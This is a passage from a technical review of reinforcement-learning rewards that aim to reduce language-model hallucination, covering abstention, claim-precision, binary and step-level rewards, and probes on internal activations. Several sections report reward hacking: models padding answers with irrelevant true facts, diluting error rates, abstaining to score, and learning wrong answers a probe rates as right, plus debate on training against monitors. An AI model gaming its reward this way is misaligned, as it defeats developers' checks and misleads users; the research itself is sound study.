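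Che and colleagues propose removing abstention from training. The model always answers and reports its confidence, and the team applies the threshold afterwards. They use a reward like Damani and colleagues' but recommend giving correctness a weight greater than 1. With a weight of 1, the expected reward is p², so raising the chance of a right answer from 0 to 10% adds only 0.01. With a weight of 2 it adds 0.11, which rewards attempts at hard questions more strongly. On the mixture of questions that had caused the collapse, the method raised coverage from 47% to about 80% and accuracy from 43% to 69%. However, the confidence came from a small classifier that read the model's internal state, so the experiment does not show that confidence stated in words would work as well.

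A team can also recover some answers after training by asking again when the model abstains. Mohamadi and colleagues gave the puzzle model trained at c = 1 up to 64 attempts and kept its first response that wasn't an abstention. Right answers rose from 77.5% to 92.5%, and wrong answers from about 3% to 7%.

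## Rewards and penalties for long answers and reasoning steps

A long answer usually mixes true and false claims, so a team that penalises errors has to choose a measure, such as the share of claims that are supported, the number of false claims, or whether the answer contains any error. It also has to choose which parts of the answer to penalise. GRPO normally gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, so if an answer with 18 true claims and 2 false ones scores below its group's average, the update makes all 20 claims less likely.

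The table scores three possible answers to the same prompt in four ways.

| Answer | Share of claims that are true | 1 if there are no errors, otherwise 0 | Minus the number of false claims | True claims minus false claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 true, 0 false | 100% | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 18 true, 2 false | 90% | 0 | −2 | 16 |
| 45 true, 5 false | 90% | 0 | −5 | 40 |

The two-claim answer does best on every score except the last, on which the answer with the most errors does best. None of the scores depends on whether the claims answer the question.

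### Precision, detail and relevance

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues built a reward from factual precision, detail level and relevance, using their fast version of VeriScore to count claims. For an answer with T claims, S of them supported, it is

reward = S/(T + 1) + λ × log(1 + S) + μ × B

where B is 1 if a judge model prefers the answer to one from the starting model, and 0 otherwise. An answer in the wrong format scores −1. The weights λ and μ set the importance of detail and relevance.

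Adding 1 to the denominator avoids division by zero when an answer makes no claims. It also gives some credit for detail, since one true claim earns 0.50 and 50 true claims earn 0.98. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* that the first term therefore favours the longer of two equally precise answers, even when λ is zero.

The first term also implies a break-even rule for single claims, much like the one for short answers. Adding a claim that has probability p of being supported raises the expected score when

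p > S/(T + 1)

When 30 of an answer's 40 claims are supported, another claim is worth adding only if it has more than a 73% chance of being supported. The detail term lowers this threshold to 72% with λ = 0.01 and to 65% with λ = 0.1.

The researchers started from Llama 3.1 8B. They ran supervised fine-tuning on one set of prompts, then reinforcement learning on about 4,000 others, using Dr. GRPO with four rollouts per prompt. They tried several weights. The table gives averages over six benchmarks. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the starting model's.

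| Reward | λ | μ | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision, detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision, relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
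| All three | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

A team looking only at precision would have picked the combination of precision and detail, which has the lowest win rate in the table. The researchers read the answers and found that the model had added general facts with little bearing on the question. The answer about the lawyer Leon Wildes, in which the model said it knew little about him and then recited immigration law, is an extreme case of the same hack.

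That answer earns a high reward under the formula. Suppose it contains 30 true facts about immigration law, while an honest attempt at a biography makes 12 claims, 8 of them supported. The first term is 0.97 for the immigration answer and 0.62 for the biography. With a μ of 0.1, winning the relevance comparison raises the biography's score only to 0.72. The relevance term can reverse a ranking only when the first-term scores are within 0.1 of each other. It probably worked in the experiment because rollouts for the same prompt often score that close together, so it could steer the model away from irrelevance before extreme answers became common.

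For their main model, the researchers set λ to zero and kept the precision and relevance terms. Precision rose by 23.1 points over the starting model, and the number of supported claims rose by 23%. A λ of 0.01 is also defensible for a team that wants more detail, but at 0.1 the win rate fell below 50% again. No human checked the results, partly because the researchers estimated that this would cost about $4 per response.

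The independent evidence is less encouraging. Amatya and colleagues reran the method with a tenth of the original training, updating only a small adapter (a limited set of extra weights) instead of the whole model. Precision on biographies rose only from 35.8% to 36.9%, while supported claims fell from 12.1 to 10.9. A run this short is weak evidence about what the full method can do. They also trained this method and four others on the same starting model, and found no significant improvement except in two results on long answers. They found true but irrelevant claims in 36% of this method's biographies, although the reward included the relevance term. Removing irrelevant claims lowered measured precision by 4 to 15 points for every method that gave long answers, which suggests that a team should check the relevance of each claim as well as of the whole answer.

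### Rewarding only error-free answers

Chen, Asai and colleagues use a much simpler reward: 1 if their detector finds no contradiction in the whole answer, and 0 otherwise. They compared this binary reward with a VeriScore reward and with a general quality rating from a language model. These are the results for Qwen3-8B:

| Reward | Hallucination rate, long answers | Wrong over all questions, short answers | AlpacaEval | Average of ten general benchmarks |
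|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 | 61.6 |
| Quality rating | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0 | 60.6 |
| VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 | 59.6 |
| Binary | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 | 62.2 |

Training on the quality rating made long answers less truthful. In one example, correcting a factual error raised an answer's rating by only 0.1 on a scale of 0 to 10. The binary and VeriScore rewards reduced hallucination in long answers by similar amounts, but the VeriScore reward lowered the AlpacaEval score by 12.5 points, while the binary reward lowered it by less than one. On the smaller Qwen3-4B, the VeriScore reward lowered the score by only 3.3 points.

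The binary reward made biographies much shorter without removing many true claims. The average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of true claims went from 8.8 to 8.6. False claims therefore fell from about 21 per biography to 5.

This result is surprising because the reward gives no credit for detail, and every additional claim that might be wrong lowers the expected reward. An abstention also scores 1, so the break-even threshold for answering is 100%. If the reward were all that mattered, the model would do best to abstain whenever it had any doubt.

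The KL penalty is what keeps the model informative. In theory, the best policy under a reward r and a KL coefficient β gives each answer a probability proportional to

π_ref × exp(r/β)

Two answers that both score 1 therefore keep the relative probabilities they had in the starting model, whatever their style. With a graded score, even small differences can change these probabilities greatly. When β = 0.001, scoring just 0.01 higher multiplies an answer's relative probability by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. If the detector slightly favours vague statements, the optimal policy would therefore produce almost nothing else. Real training stops well before this optimum, but small biases in a graded score can still matter.

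The binary reward method also depends on the coefficient that keeps the model near its starting point. When Chen, Asai and colleagues tested different values, 0.001 produced very short, uninformative answers that scored well on hallucination but badly on AlpacaEval. Raising the coefficient to 0.003 prevented this. Their main 8B run used 0.001 without the same problem, and their 4B run used 0.003, so the safe value probably depends on the model. A team that adopts the binary reward should track the number of supported claims while tuning the coefficient.

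On short questions, the model learned to abstain even though abstaining earned no reward beyond that for passing the check. After training, it abstained on 55.2% of PopQA questions and 27.5% of GPQA questions when the prompt allowed this. Of the PopQA answers it attempted, 40.2% were right, compared with 22.3% before training. On GPQA, the share was 60.9%, up from 49.4%. Based on these figures, the model avoided about 18 wrong answers for each right answer it lost on PopQA, and about five on GPQA. When the prompt required a best guess, accuracy was slightly higher than before training on both sets, so the model had not forgotten the answers.

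### Binary or graded?

Chen, Asai and colleagues argue that graded scores give partial credit for changes of style. In their examples, a model trained on VeriScore wrote more general, superficial text, which is easier to support than specific detail. They also tested three alternatives:

- a VeriScore reward converted to 1 or 0 at a threshold of 0.5
- the share of claims that the documents did not contradict
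- a factuality rating from 0 to 10 by the same judge as the binary reward

All three damaged the quality of answers. The thresholded VeriScore failed even though it is also a binary reward, so the advantage must come at least partly from judging the whole response for contradictions.

However, the VeriScore reward in this comparison, as they describe it, has no relevance term. It resembles the precision-only reward that Chen, Kulikov and colleagues had already found to lower the win rate to 43.5%. When Chen, Kulikov and colleagues added relevance, the win rate rose to 54.4%. The comparison is good evidence against rewarding precision alone, but it does not show that a binary reward is better than precision combined with relevance. That would require testing both rewards on the same model with the same detector.

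Binary rewards also give GRPO less to learn from. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of practical lessons on reinforcement learning, recommends graded rewards for this reason, unless the task is pass or fail and the model already succeeds some of the time. If only one answer in 20 passes, 66% of groups of eight contain no passing answer, and every advantage in those groups is zero. This is less of a problem under the contradiction rule than under a rule that requires support for every claim, because more answers pass. A team can measure the starting model's pass rate before choosing a reward.

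### Supplied texts and the pull towards brevity

When the user supplies a text, the detector can check every claim against it, and the penalty can cover anything the text does not support. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, gave a long answer 1 point if every claim had support and 0 otherwise. They subtracted up to 0.2 each for formatting errors and lack of information. On FACTS Grounding, a test of answers based on documents, the share of Qwen3-4B's responses with no unsupported claim rose from 47.1% to 82.4%. But the average response shrank from 8.5 claims to 4.5, and the measure counts a refusal as correct. The number of supported claims per response (claims multiplied by claim-level accuracy) fell from about 7.1 to about 4.2.

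They tried two other fixes for the short answers. The first gave a point when a judge rated the new answer more informative than the original model's. It did not increase the number of claims, perhaps because the judge penalised the errors in the original answers. The second scored the number of claims relative to the original answer. It made answers longer but gave the lowest accuracy on all three long-answer benchmarks. Replacing the 0–1 score with the share of supported claims made little difference. This group had removed the KL penalty, so the short answers are consistent with what Chen, Asai and colleagues saw under a weak KL penalty.

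A follow-up from the same group, *From Refuse to Richness* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), replaces general measures of detail with a checklist for each question. Two language models propose the points that a good answer should contain, and a third merges their lists and separates required points from optional ones. Coverage is 0.8 times the share of required points that the answer includes. Once it includes all of them, optional points can add up to 0.2. The full reward is

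reward = 0.5 × G + 0.4 × coverage + 0.1 × B

where G is 1 if no sentence lacks support, and B is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to the starting model's. Under this formula, a fully supported answer that covers two of five required points scores at least 0.63. A complete answer with one unsupported sentence scores at most 0.50, but it still earns something, so the model has a reason to keep trying to answer in full.

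The table compares this reward with simpler ones on two models. "Error-free" is the share of answers with no unsupported or contradicted sentence.

| Reward | Qwen3-4B: error-free | Coverage | Claims | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B: error-free | Coverage | Claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.4% | 0.46 | 16.0 | 20.6% | 0.36 | 19.4 |
| Support only | 41.2% | 0.33 | 11.7 | 51.2% | 0.16 | 8.6 |
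| Support, detail, relevance | 30.8% | 0.42 | 19.9 | 49.6% | 0.22 | 8.9 |
| Support, checklist, relevance | 27.3% | 0.50 | 24.9 | 38.2% | 0.46 | 17.8 |
| Checklist only | 9.7% | 0.55 | 36.0 | 14.9% | 0.53 | 34.5 |

The third row adapts Chen, Kulikov and colleagues' detail and relevance terms, with 0–1 support in place of precision. These terms restored the length of Qwen's answers but had almost no effect on the other model. Adding the checklist kept coverage above its starting level for both models, though Qwen lost most of its gain in error-free answers. The support-only reward also damaged unrelated skills. On creative-writing prompts, Qwen's win rate against a fixed competitor fell from 20.8% to 10.8%, which is a good reason to include open-ended writing among the guardrails.

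A checklist without a penalty for hallucination has the opposite problem, because a model can earn credit for covering a required point by inventing something about it. Such a checklist more than halved Qwen's share of error-free answers. *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026) reports a milder effect, with training on a checklist reward making answers longer and raising the failure rate on items about avoiding hallucination by about 2%.

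### Dilution, and a penalty tied to task success

A model can also lower its hallucination rate by adding trivial true claims, without removing any false ones. Suppose an answer about a drug makes 10 claims and gets 2 wrong, including the dose. Its hallucination rate is 20%. If the model adds 30 trivial claims, such as that patients should follow their doctor's advice, it has 2 false claims in 40 and a rate of 5%. The patient still reads the wrong dose, but a penalty proportional to the rate has fallen by three-quarters. A team can spot this by logging the number of false claims per answer alongside the rate.

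Penalising the number of false claims instead would remove the benefit of padding but encourage short answers. *Baichuan-M3* (2026), a technical report on a medical model from the Chinese company Baichuan, describes both hacks and tries to prevent them with a weighted rate and a variable penalty.

The weighted rate works as follows:

1. A small model splits the answer into claims, and a search-based detector labels each one as supported, refuted or uncertain.
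2. The program groups claims with similar meanings and keeps one from each group, so that repeating a fact in other words does not count twice.
3. It gives each remaining claim a weight w, which is the highest similarity between the claim's embedding and that of any sentence in the answer.
4. It computes the factual reward.

factual reward = −(sum of w over refuted and uncertain claims) / (sum of w over all claims)

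If the 30 extra claims in the drug example express only five distinct new facts, step 2 leaves 15 claims in all. With equal weights, the penalty is 2/15, or 13%, instead of 5%. If the 30 claims are all different but each has a third of the weight of an original claim, the penalty is 10%. Both figures are still below the original 20%, so the method reduces dilution but doesn't eliminate it.

The weight may also fail to concentrate the penalty on core medical errors, as *Baichuan-M3* says it should, because the formula compares a claim only with the sentences of the answer, not with the question or the diagnosis. A trivial fact in a sentence of its own closely matches that sentence and could get a weight near 1. Thirty such facts would bring the penalty back down to about 5%. Weighting claims by their similarity to the question, or to a checklist of required points, would address this more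 directly.

The second part of the method adjusts the penalty to how well the answer performs its task. A judge scores the answer against a list of medical criteria, giving a task reward between 0 and 1. The total is

total reward = task reward + g × factual reward

g = σ(10 × (task reward − 0.85)/0.2)

where σ is the logistic function. The purpose of this gate is to let a weak model learn to give good medical answers before the factual penalty makes it cautious. The penalty is almost absent below a task reward of 0.75 and almost complete above 0.95. The table shows the effect on answers in which the weighted share of refuted and uncertain claims is 20%.

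| Task reward | Share of the penalty applied | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.1% | 0.700 |
| 0.80 | 8% | 0.785 |
| 0.85 | 50% | 0.750 |
| 0.90 | 92% | 0.715 |
| 0.95 | 99% | 0.751 |
| 1.00 | 99.9% | 0.800 |

At this hallucination rate, an answer with a task reward of 0.80 earns more than one with 0.90, so the model can gain by answering slightly worse. The gate's slope is at most 12.5, so this problem arises only when the weighted rate is above 1/12.5, or 8%. It hardly matters for Baichuan's model, whose hallucination rate was already near 8% without the factual reward. A team starting from a model like Llama 3.1 8B, with half its claims unsupported, would need a gate with a gentler slope.

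With the factual reward, refuted claims fell from 4.68% to 2.45% and uncertain ones from 3.64% to 2.07%. The score on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, fell only from 66.2 to 65.1. In a separate comparison, a fixed penalty reduced hallucination by a similar amount but severely lowered the HealthBench score. Training on the task reward alone raised that score but also raised the hallucination rate to about 8%. These results support combining weighting and gating, though they do not show how much each contributes. The evaluation used a more careful version of the training detector, so some of the improvement may reflect errors that both versions share.

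### Penalties for individual reasoning steps

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. If the reward depends only on the final answer, a false step that happens to lead to the right answer gets the same positive advantage as a true one. Atmakuru and Goyal's experiments showed that falsehoods reinforced in this way can persist in the model.

Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, found that models with heavy training in reasoning hallucinated more than models without it. On TruthfulQA, DeepSeek-V3 gave truthful answers to 53.0% of questions and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 to 45.2%. They also read 200 cases from HaluEval that only DeepSeek-V3 had answered correctly, and traced most of DeepSeek-R1's errors to incorrect reasoning steps. The two models differ in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the reward.

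They offer three reasons why rewarding only correct answers could increase hallucination:

- **Noisy updates.** If an answer has probability p of being right, most rollouts on a hard question give no signal and a few give a large one. The variance of the update, divided by its squared mean, is (1 − p)/p. This is 1 when p is 50% and 99 when p is 1%.
- **Exploration.** To find rare correct answers, the model has to keep trying varied ones, and many of these are false.
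- **Confident errors.** A model that always gives the same wrong answer always scores 0, so the reward provides no reason to change it.

These arguments explain why such training can be unstable and leave errors uncorrected, but they explain less well why it would add new errors. For instance, the exploration argument holds only if the model keeps its answers varied, and reinforcement learning often makes them less varied.

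Li and Ng's method, FSPO, moves part of the penalty to the sentence that contains the error. A detector compares each sentence of the reasoning with Wikipedia passages supplied with the training question. A sentence scores +1 if the passages support it, −1 if they contradict it and 0 if they do neither, as with "Wait, let me check." The rollout's reward is 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, plus the average sentence score. GRPO turns these rewards into advantages as usual, and the program then adjusts the sign for each sentence:

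| Sentence | In a rollout with advantage +1.2 | In a rollout with advantage −0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | +1.2 | +0.8 |
| Neither | +1.2 | −0.8 |
| Contradicted | −1.2 | −0.8 |

The rule therefore makes true steps more likely even in failed attempts, and false steps less likely even in successful ones. The size of the change still depends on the whole rollout, so, oddly, a true sentence in a very bad rollout with an advantage of −2 is boosted more than the same sentence in an average one. The rule also rewards every supported sentence, relevant or not, so a model could learn to pad its reasoning with memorised facts.

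FSPO training on 2,000 factual questions and 8,000 mathematics problems raised Qwen2.5 7B's truthful answers on TruthfulQA from 38.2% to 58.4% and its accuracy on GSM8K from 65.2% to 89.5%. These gains include the effect of ordinary reinforcement learning on a base model that had received little of it, so plain GRPO on the same data is a fairer comparison. FSPO did better than GRPO on both HaluEval and a set of mathematics problems. It also beat a version that used the combined reward without changing any signs, which suggests that applying the penalty to individual sentences helped. However, in this part of HaluEval the model chooses between a correct and a hallucinated answer, so the score does not measure how often the model writes false statements itself. HaluEval accuracy peaked with 2,000 factual training questions, and using 8,000 lowered performance in mathematics.

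*Baichuan-M3* also supports local penalties, though for a different kind of error. In simulated medical consultations, penalising the whole conversation for repeated questions reduced repetition but made the questioning much less logical. The developers then lowered the reward only for the step that broke a rule, and calculated the group's average reward before applying any penalty. This reduced repetition and kept the questioning coherent. A team could penalise a false reasoning step in the same way. *FARCA* (2026) argues that even a step is too large a unit, since one step can contain both true and false facts. Its finer-grained method beat FaithRL, which works on whole steps, by an average of 1.75 points on four hallucination benchmarks.

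Ren, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *KnowRL*, also check the reasoning. They split it into single facts, compare each with a knowledge base, and add the share of supported facts to the reward for the whole rollout, rather than penalising particular sentences. A right answer adds 2 points, a refusal adds 1 and a wrong answer subtracts 1. The format adds or subtracts another point. Without the factual term, answering has a higher expected reward than refusing only if the chance of being right is above 67%.

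For a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, this reduced wrong answers on SimpleQA from 78.0% to 57.7%. Refusals rose from 20.3% to 40.7%, so right answers stayed at about 1.7%, or 5 of the 300 test questions. The gain came entirely from abstaining more. Removing one part of the reward at a time shows which part was responsible:

| Reward, in addition to format | Wrong, SimpleQA | Wrong, Chinese SimpleQA |
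|---|---|---|
| None | 74.0% | 74.3% |
| Supported facts in the reasoning | 80.7% | 75.3% |
| Answer | 60.7% | 41.0% |
| Both | 57.7% | 58.3% |
| Both, but a refusal scores −1 | 78.7% | 84.3% |

Checking the reasoning did not reduce wrong answers by itself. Adding this factual term to the answer reward lowered them by 3 points in English, which is within the noise for 300 questions, and raised them by 17 points in Chinese. The reward for refusing was what mattered. With a refusal scored at −1, the break-even threshold drops to zero. Refusals still increased early in training but fell sharply later as the model learned to guess. The factual term may still help with reasoning, since it gave the best score on GPQA's science questions when used without the answer reward. Amatya and colleagues also found the method fragile, as runs with the published learning rate, or without the initial supervised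 fine-tuning, collapsed into refusing.

For long answers, a 2025 study by Wang, Yang and colleagues compared checking every claim in the reasoning, checking only a summary of it, and ignoring it. Checking every claim helped when the model was given source texts but made its answers less accurate when it wasn't, possibly because the judge counted as false some tentative steps that the model later corrected. The researchers chose to check the summary, but on FACTS Grounding this produced slightly fewer error-free responses than ignoring the reasoning (79.4% against 82.4% for Qwen3-4B). Checking individual steps therefore looks most worthwhile when each question comes with passages that can confirm or contradict them, as in Li and Ng's training data. Without such passages, a team would do better to concentrate on checking the final answer.

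## Using the model's internal activations to detect and penalise hallucination

A probe is a small classifier that takes as input the model's activations, the numbers that each layer of the network computes for each token. The model already computes these when it generates text, so a simple probe adds almost no computation. It also avoids most of the searches and judge calls that slow down text-based detectors. Most of the work is labelling enough answers to train the probe beforehand.

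### How to train a probe

In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to find invented names, dates, citations and similar details, which they call entities. The procedure has four steps:

1. The model answers thousands of prompts that call for specific facts, on subjects such as famous people, medicine and court cases.
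2. Claude 4 Sonnet, equipped with web search, marks the entities in each answer and labels them as supported, not supported or lacking enough information. The researchers count the last two as hallucinated.
3. A program records the activations for every token at one layer, about 95% of the way through the network.
4. A classifier learns to predict the labels from the activations.

The simplest classifier is linear:

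p = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the list of activations for a token, w holds one learned weight for each activation, b is a constant and σ is the logistic function. The result, p, is the estimated probability that the token belongs to a hallucinated entity. An entity's score is the highest score of any token in it, because the error may occupy only part of the entity. In "born in 2002", for example, only the final digits may be wrong.

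Obeso and colleagues also tested a version that trains a small adapter in the earlier layers together with the probe. This version is more accurate, but the adapter changes the model's behaviour unless a KL penalty constrains it. A linear probe alone doesn't change the model, so it is the safer choice for comparing checkpoints.

Errors in the labels limit how good a probe can be. A person who checked 50 entities agreed with Claude on 84%. In Wikipedia passages with planted errors, Claude found 81% of the errors but also flagged 16% of the unchanged entities. At these rates, if 20% of a model's entities were false, 44% of the entities Claude labelled "hallucinated" would be true.

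### How well probes detect hallucination

The usual measure of a probe is AUC (also called AUROC), the chance that a random hallucinated item scores higher than a random sound one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. AUC does not depend on a threshold, but a team that wants to flag claims has to choose one. At that threshold, recall is the share of hallucinated items that the probe flags, and precision is the share of flagged items that are hallucinated.

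The table gives results for Llama 3.3 70B. The last column sets the threshold so that the probe flags 10% of sound items.

| Test | Semantic entropy, AUC | Linear probe, AUC | Probe with adapter, AUC | Probe with adapter, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 72% |
| Long medical answers | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 71% |
| Short trivia answers | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 95% |
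| Mathematics | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 65% |

The probes beat semantic entropy on every test, including the medical and mathematical ones, whose prompts were not in the training data. But precision can be poor even when AUC is high. With 72% recall and a 10% false-alarm rate, precision is 64% if 20% of the entities are false, and only 27% if 5% are.

Probes trained on long answers also worked well on short ones, but probes trained only on short answers had an AUC about 0.10 lower on long ones. A probe attached to one model could also detect hallucinations in another model's text, usually with an AUC within 0.02 to 0.04 of that for its own model's text. A team can therefore run a probe on a second model that only reads the text, though this requires an extra pass through that model.

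These probes detect false entities, so they can miss a false relationship between two real ones, and the researchers did not train them to detect conflicts with a supplied document. They are also too weak to use as a simple filter. When Obeso and colleagues made models abstain as soon as a token's score passed a threshold, reducing hallucination meaningfully also eliminated about half of the correct answers.

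Another idea is to push the model's activations in the direction that the probe associates with truth while the model writes. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) tested this on seven models and reports that hallucinations were consistently easier to detect than to correct. Using the probe's score as a reward instead allows reinforcement learning to determine how the model should change.

### Rewarding a model for repairing its claims

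In *Features as Rewards* (2026), Prasad, Watts and colleagues used the internal activations of Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, to detect and penalise hallucination. They work at Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of neural networks.

The researchers first sampled four answers to each of about 21,000 prompts. Gemini 2.5 Pro split the answers into about 5 million claims and checked each one twice using web search. It found 65% supported and 23% unsupported, and could not determine whether the rest were supported. Gemma could then correct, retract or keep each unsupported claim, and Gemini graded the corrections and retractions. Only 15% of the corrections fixed the error, while 69% of the retractions withdrew it.

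These labels trained four probes. One locates claims, one estimates whether a claim is false, one grades corrections and one grades retractions. A training step then works as follows:

1. The model in training writes long answers.
2. A frozen copy of the original Gemma reads the answers, and the first probe marks where each claim begins and ends.
3. The second probe scores the claims, and the program takes a sample of those that score at least 0.7.
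4. For each sampled claim, the model writes 32 possible repairs in a separate context.
5. The original Gemma, prompted as a judge, checks that each repair is readable and specific, and whether it corrects, retracts or keeps the claim.
6. The frozen copy reads the repair, and the probe for corrections or retractions estimates the probability that it succeeded. This estimate supplies the reward.
7. The update compares each repair with the others for the same claim.

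In one case, Gemma had written that the baseball player Babe Ruth won the World Series 12 times, and the trained model added that the real number was seven. A correction like this can earn a reward of up to 0.95, while keeping the claim earns nothing. A retraction can earn only about 0.62, because retracting is easier and the researchers wanted the model to supply the right fact when it knew it.

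The probes drew on information that Gemma could not express well in words. The researchers sampled 256 repairs per claim from the untrained model and used the probes to help choose one. The chosen repair succeeded 34% of the time, compared with 22% when Gemma's written ratings were used instead of the probes and 17% when the repair was chosen at random. In an earlier version of the project, training on Gemma's written ratings made the model hallucinate more.

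### Where the 58% reduction comes from

Prasad and colleagues report 58% less hallucination, but that figure describes the trained model together with its probes. At test time, the probes scan the answer as the model writes it. When they flag a claim, the model inserts a repair straight after it and continues from there. The counts in the paper allow a breakdown:

| Set-up | False claims per answer | Reduction, in points |
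|---|---|---|
| Original model | 17.5 | – |
| Trained model alone | 15.8 | 10 |
| Trained model, with repairs in the text | 9.6 | 35 |
| The same, not counting claims it repaired | 7.4 | 13 |

The last row also adds back the true claims that the model wrongly changed or withdrew.

A team that deployed the trained model without the probes would get only the 10% relative reduction in false claims, from about 28% of all claims to 25%. The number of claims per answer barely changed, from 63.6 before training to 63.4 after, so the model did not achieve this by saying less. The reduction is still notable because the reward scored only the repairs and never the original answers. But it is much smaller than the 39% relative reduction that the binary text-based reward achieved on Qwen3-8B, although that experiment used a different detector and made biographies much shorter.

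The largest part, 35 points, comes from how a repair affects what the model writes next. Correcting an error early can prevent later claims that build on it, and may also make the model more careful. Much of this effect needs no training. When the original Gemma used the same probes and inserted its own repairs, hallucination fell by 31%, of which 26 points came from this effect. Training therefore added a further 27 points. Answers with repairs in the text also contained slightly fewer claims, about 59.

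The remaining 13 points come from false claims that the model wrote and then repaired. A reader still sees the error, followed by a phrase such as "actually, let me check that". With repairs in the text, 85% of the claims the monitor flagged were false (precision), and it caught 56% of the false claims (recall). The model corrected 22% of the errors the monitor caught and properly retracted another 36%. Overall, it repaired about a third of the false claims it wrote.

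### Side effects and cost

Training reduced the model's general abilities only slightly. Scores on most benchmarks stayed within about a point, although MMLU fell from 69.2 to 67.2. Gemini rated the trained model's answers higher than the original's in 50.9% of comparisons.

The trained model was much worse at defending true claims. The monitor wrongly flagged about one true claim per answer. The original Gemma kept 29–44% of these, but the trained model kept almost none. The reward encouraged this, since keeping a claim always earned zero. Including some true claims in training and rewarding the model for keeping them might prevent this.

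A mistaken repair can also derail an answer, which happened in about 3% of cases. When asked about *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, a real court case, the model at one point retracted its claim that the case existed, then alternated between discussing the case and saying it had never heard of it.

The evaluation was not independent, because Gemini both labelled the training data and measured the final result, using the same prompts for finding and checking claims. The researchers did check more than 500 examples by hand.

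The probes' main advantage is their low cost during training. Each step scores 32,768 repairs, so the first 300 steps need about 9.8 million scores. Getting these from Gemini, at $35 per thousand search requests, would have cost $344,064. The researchers instead spent about $3,818 on 12.4 hours of computing with 128 H200 GPUs.

This comparison leaves out the cost of the probes' training labels. Gemini checked each claim twice, in batches of ten, and graded about 660,000 repairs. If these requests cost the same $35 per thousand, the labels would have cost nearly $60,000. Even with that included, the probes would be more than five times cheaper on a first run, and later runs on the same model could reuse the probes.

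### Does training make a probe unreliable?

Some AI safety researchers object to using probes in training at all. Activations can reveal problems that a model's text does not show, so they are valuable for checking the model. If training rewards good probe readings, the readings may improve while the model's behaviour stays the same. Developers would then have a poor reward and would have lost an independent check on the model. Goodfire's *intentional design*, an essay about using interpretability to steer training, drew criticism of this kind.

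Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind and a co-author of the Obeso paper, responded in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*. He says safety researchers commonly believe that using model internals in training is "the most forbidden technique", but he disagrees that research on it should be off limits. He does not know whether using it on frontier models would do more good than harm, but thinks it would be a mistake not to find out. He also expects it to be very awkward to fit into the systems that now train frontier models, so he sees no imminent risk or benefit.

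Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, a post that accompanied the paper, defends the method on the grounds that the reward probes read activations from a frozen copy of the original model. The model in training therefore cannot raise its reward by changing its own internal representations, only by writing different text. The reward also does not depend on lowering the scores of the two monitoring probes.

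The results support this defence for Goodfire's run. The monitor caught 62% of the false claims in the original model's answers and 61% of those in the trained model's answers, even though it read the trained model's own activations in the second case. The reward probes also chose repairs about equally well with either model's activations.

However, a frozen copy does not make a probe accurate. The model can still learn to write hallucinations that the probe misses, just as it can with a text-based judge. Prasad and colleagues trained one model for 360 steps, which is not enough to show that the method stays safe under heavier optimisation, and they accept that further training might change their result.

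### Two less favourable tests

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, tested probes that read the activations of the model being trained instead of those of a frozen copy. They trained Qwen3-4B to write biographies, rewarding it for the number of facts, the share that were true and the general quality. The model learned to add many facts at the expense of accuracy. The researchers then tried to prevent this with a probe, and separately with a text-based judge.

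A simple penalty based on either detector did not reduce hallucination. The researchers then improved both designs by lowering the threshold for flagging an answer and using easier prompts. They also switched to a more capable judge, and dropped the answers flagged by the probe from the update instead of penalising them. With these changes, the judge reduced the hallucination rate by 86 percentage points, back to its level before training, but the probe reduced it by only 9.

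The probe failed in large part because its recall fell from 68% on its training data to only about 30% on the hallucinations that emerged during reinforcement learning. Part of this drop may have occurred because the researchers deliberately took the training data from outside the biography task.

Experiments on a coding task suggest that a detector's accuracy before training poorly predicts how well it will work as a penalty. Simulated detectors that were right 70% or 90% of the time, and made their mistakes at random, did as well as or better than real detectors of equal or higher accuracy, because random mistakes contain no pattern for a model to learn. On the same task, penalties distorted the probe's readings. Dropping flagged answers instead kept the readings stable but did not stop the model from cheating.

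*Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier* (Yeung and Ramaswamy, 2026), a Stanford student project, gives a clearer example of an accurate probe that worked badly as a reward. Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters had to combine three or four numbers to reach a target, a task whose answers a program can check exactly. The probe predicted correctness with an AUC of 0.98. When the researchers used it only to choose the best of 16 answers, accuracy rose from 55% to 67%.

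When the probe's score was the only reward, the average score rose from 0.45 to 0.99 over 100 updates, while accuracy fell from 57% to 32%. The model had learned to produce wrong answers that the probe rated as almost certainly right.

In another run, they multiplied the probe's score by the result of the exact check, so a wrong answer could receive a reward of at most 0.1, however highly the probe rated it. The exact check kept the probe from doing harm, but the probe added little. Accuracy reached 61%, compared with 58% for a model trained on the exact check alone, a difference too small to be reliable.

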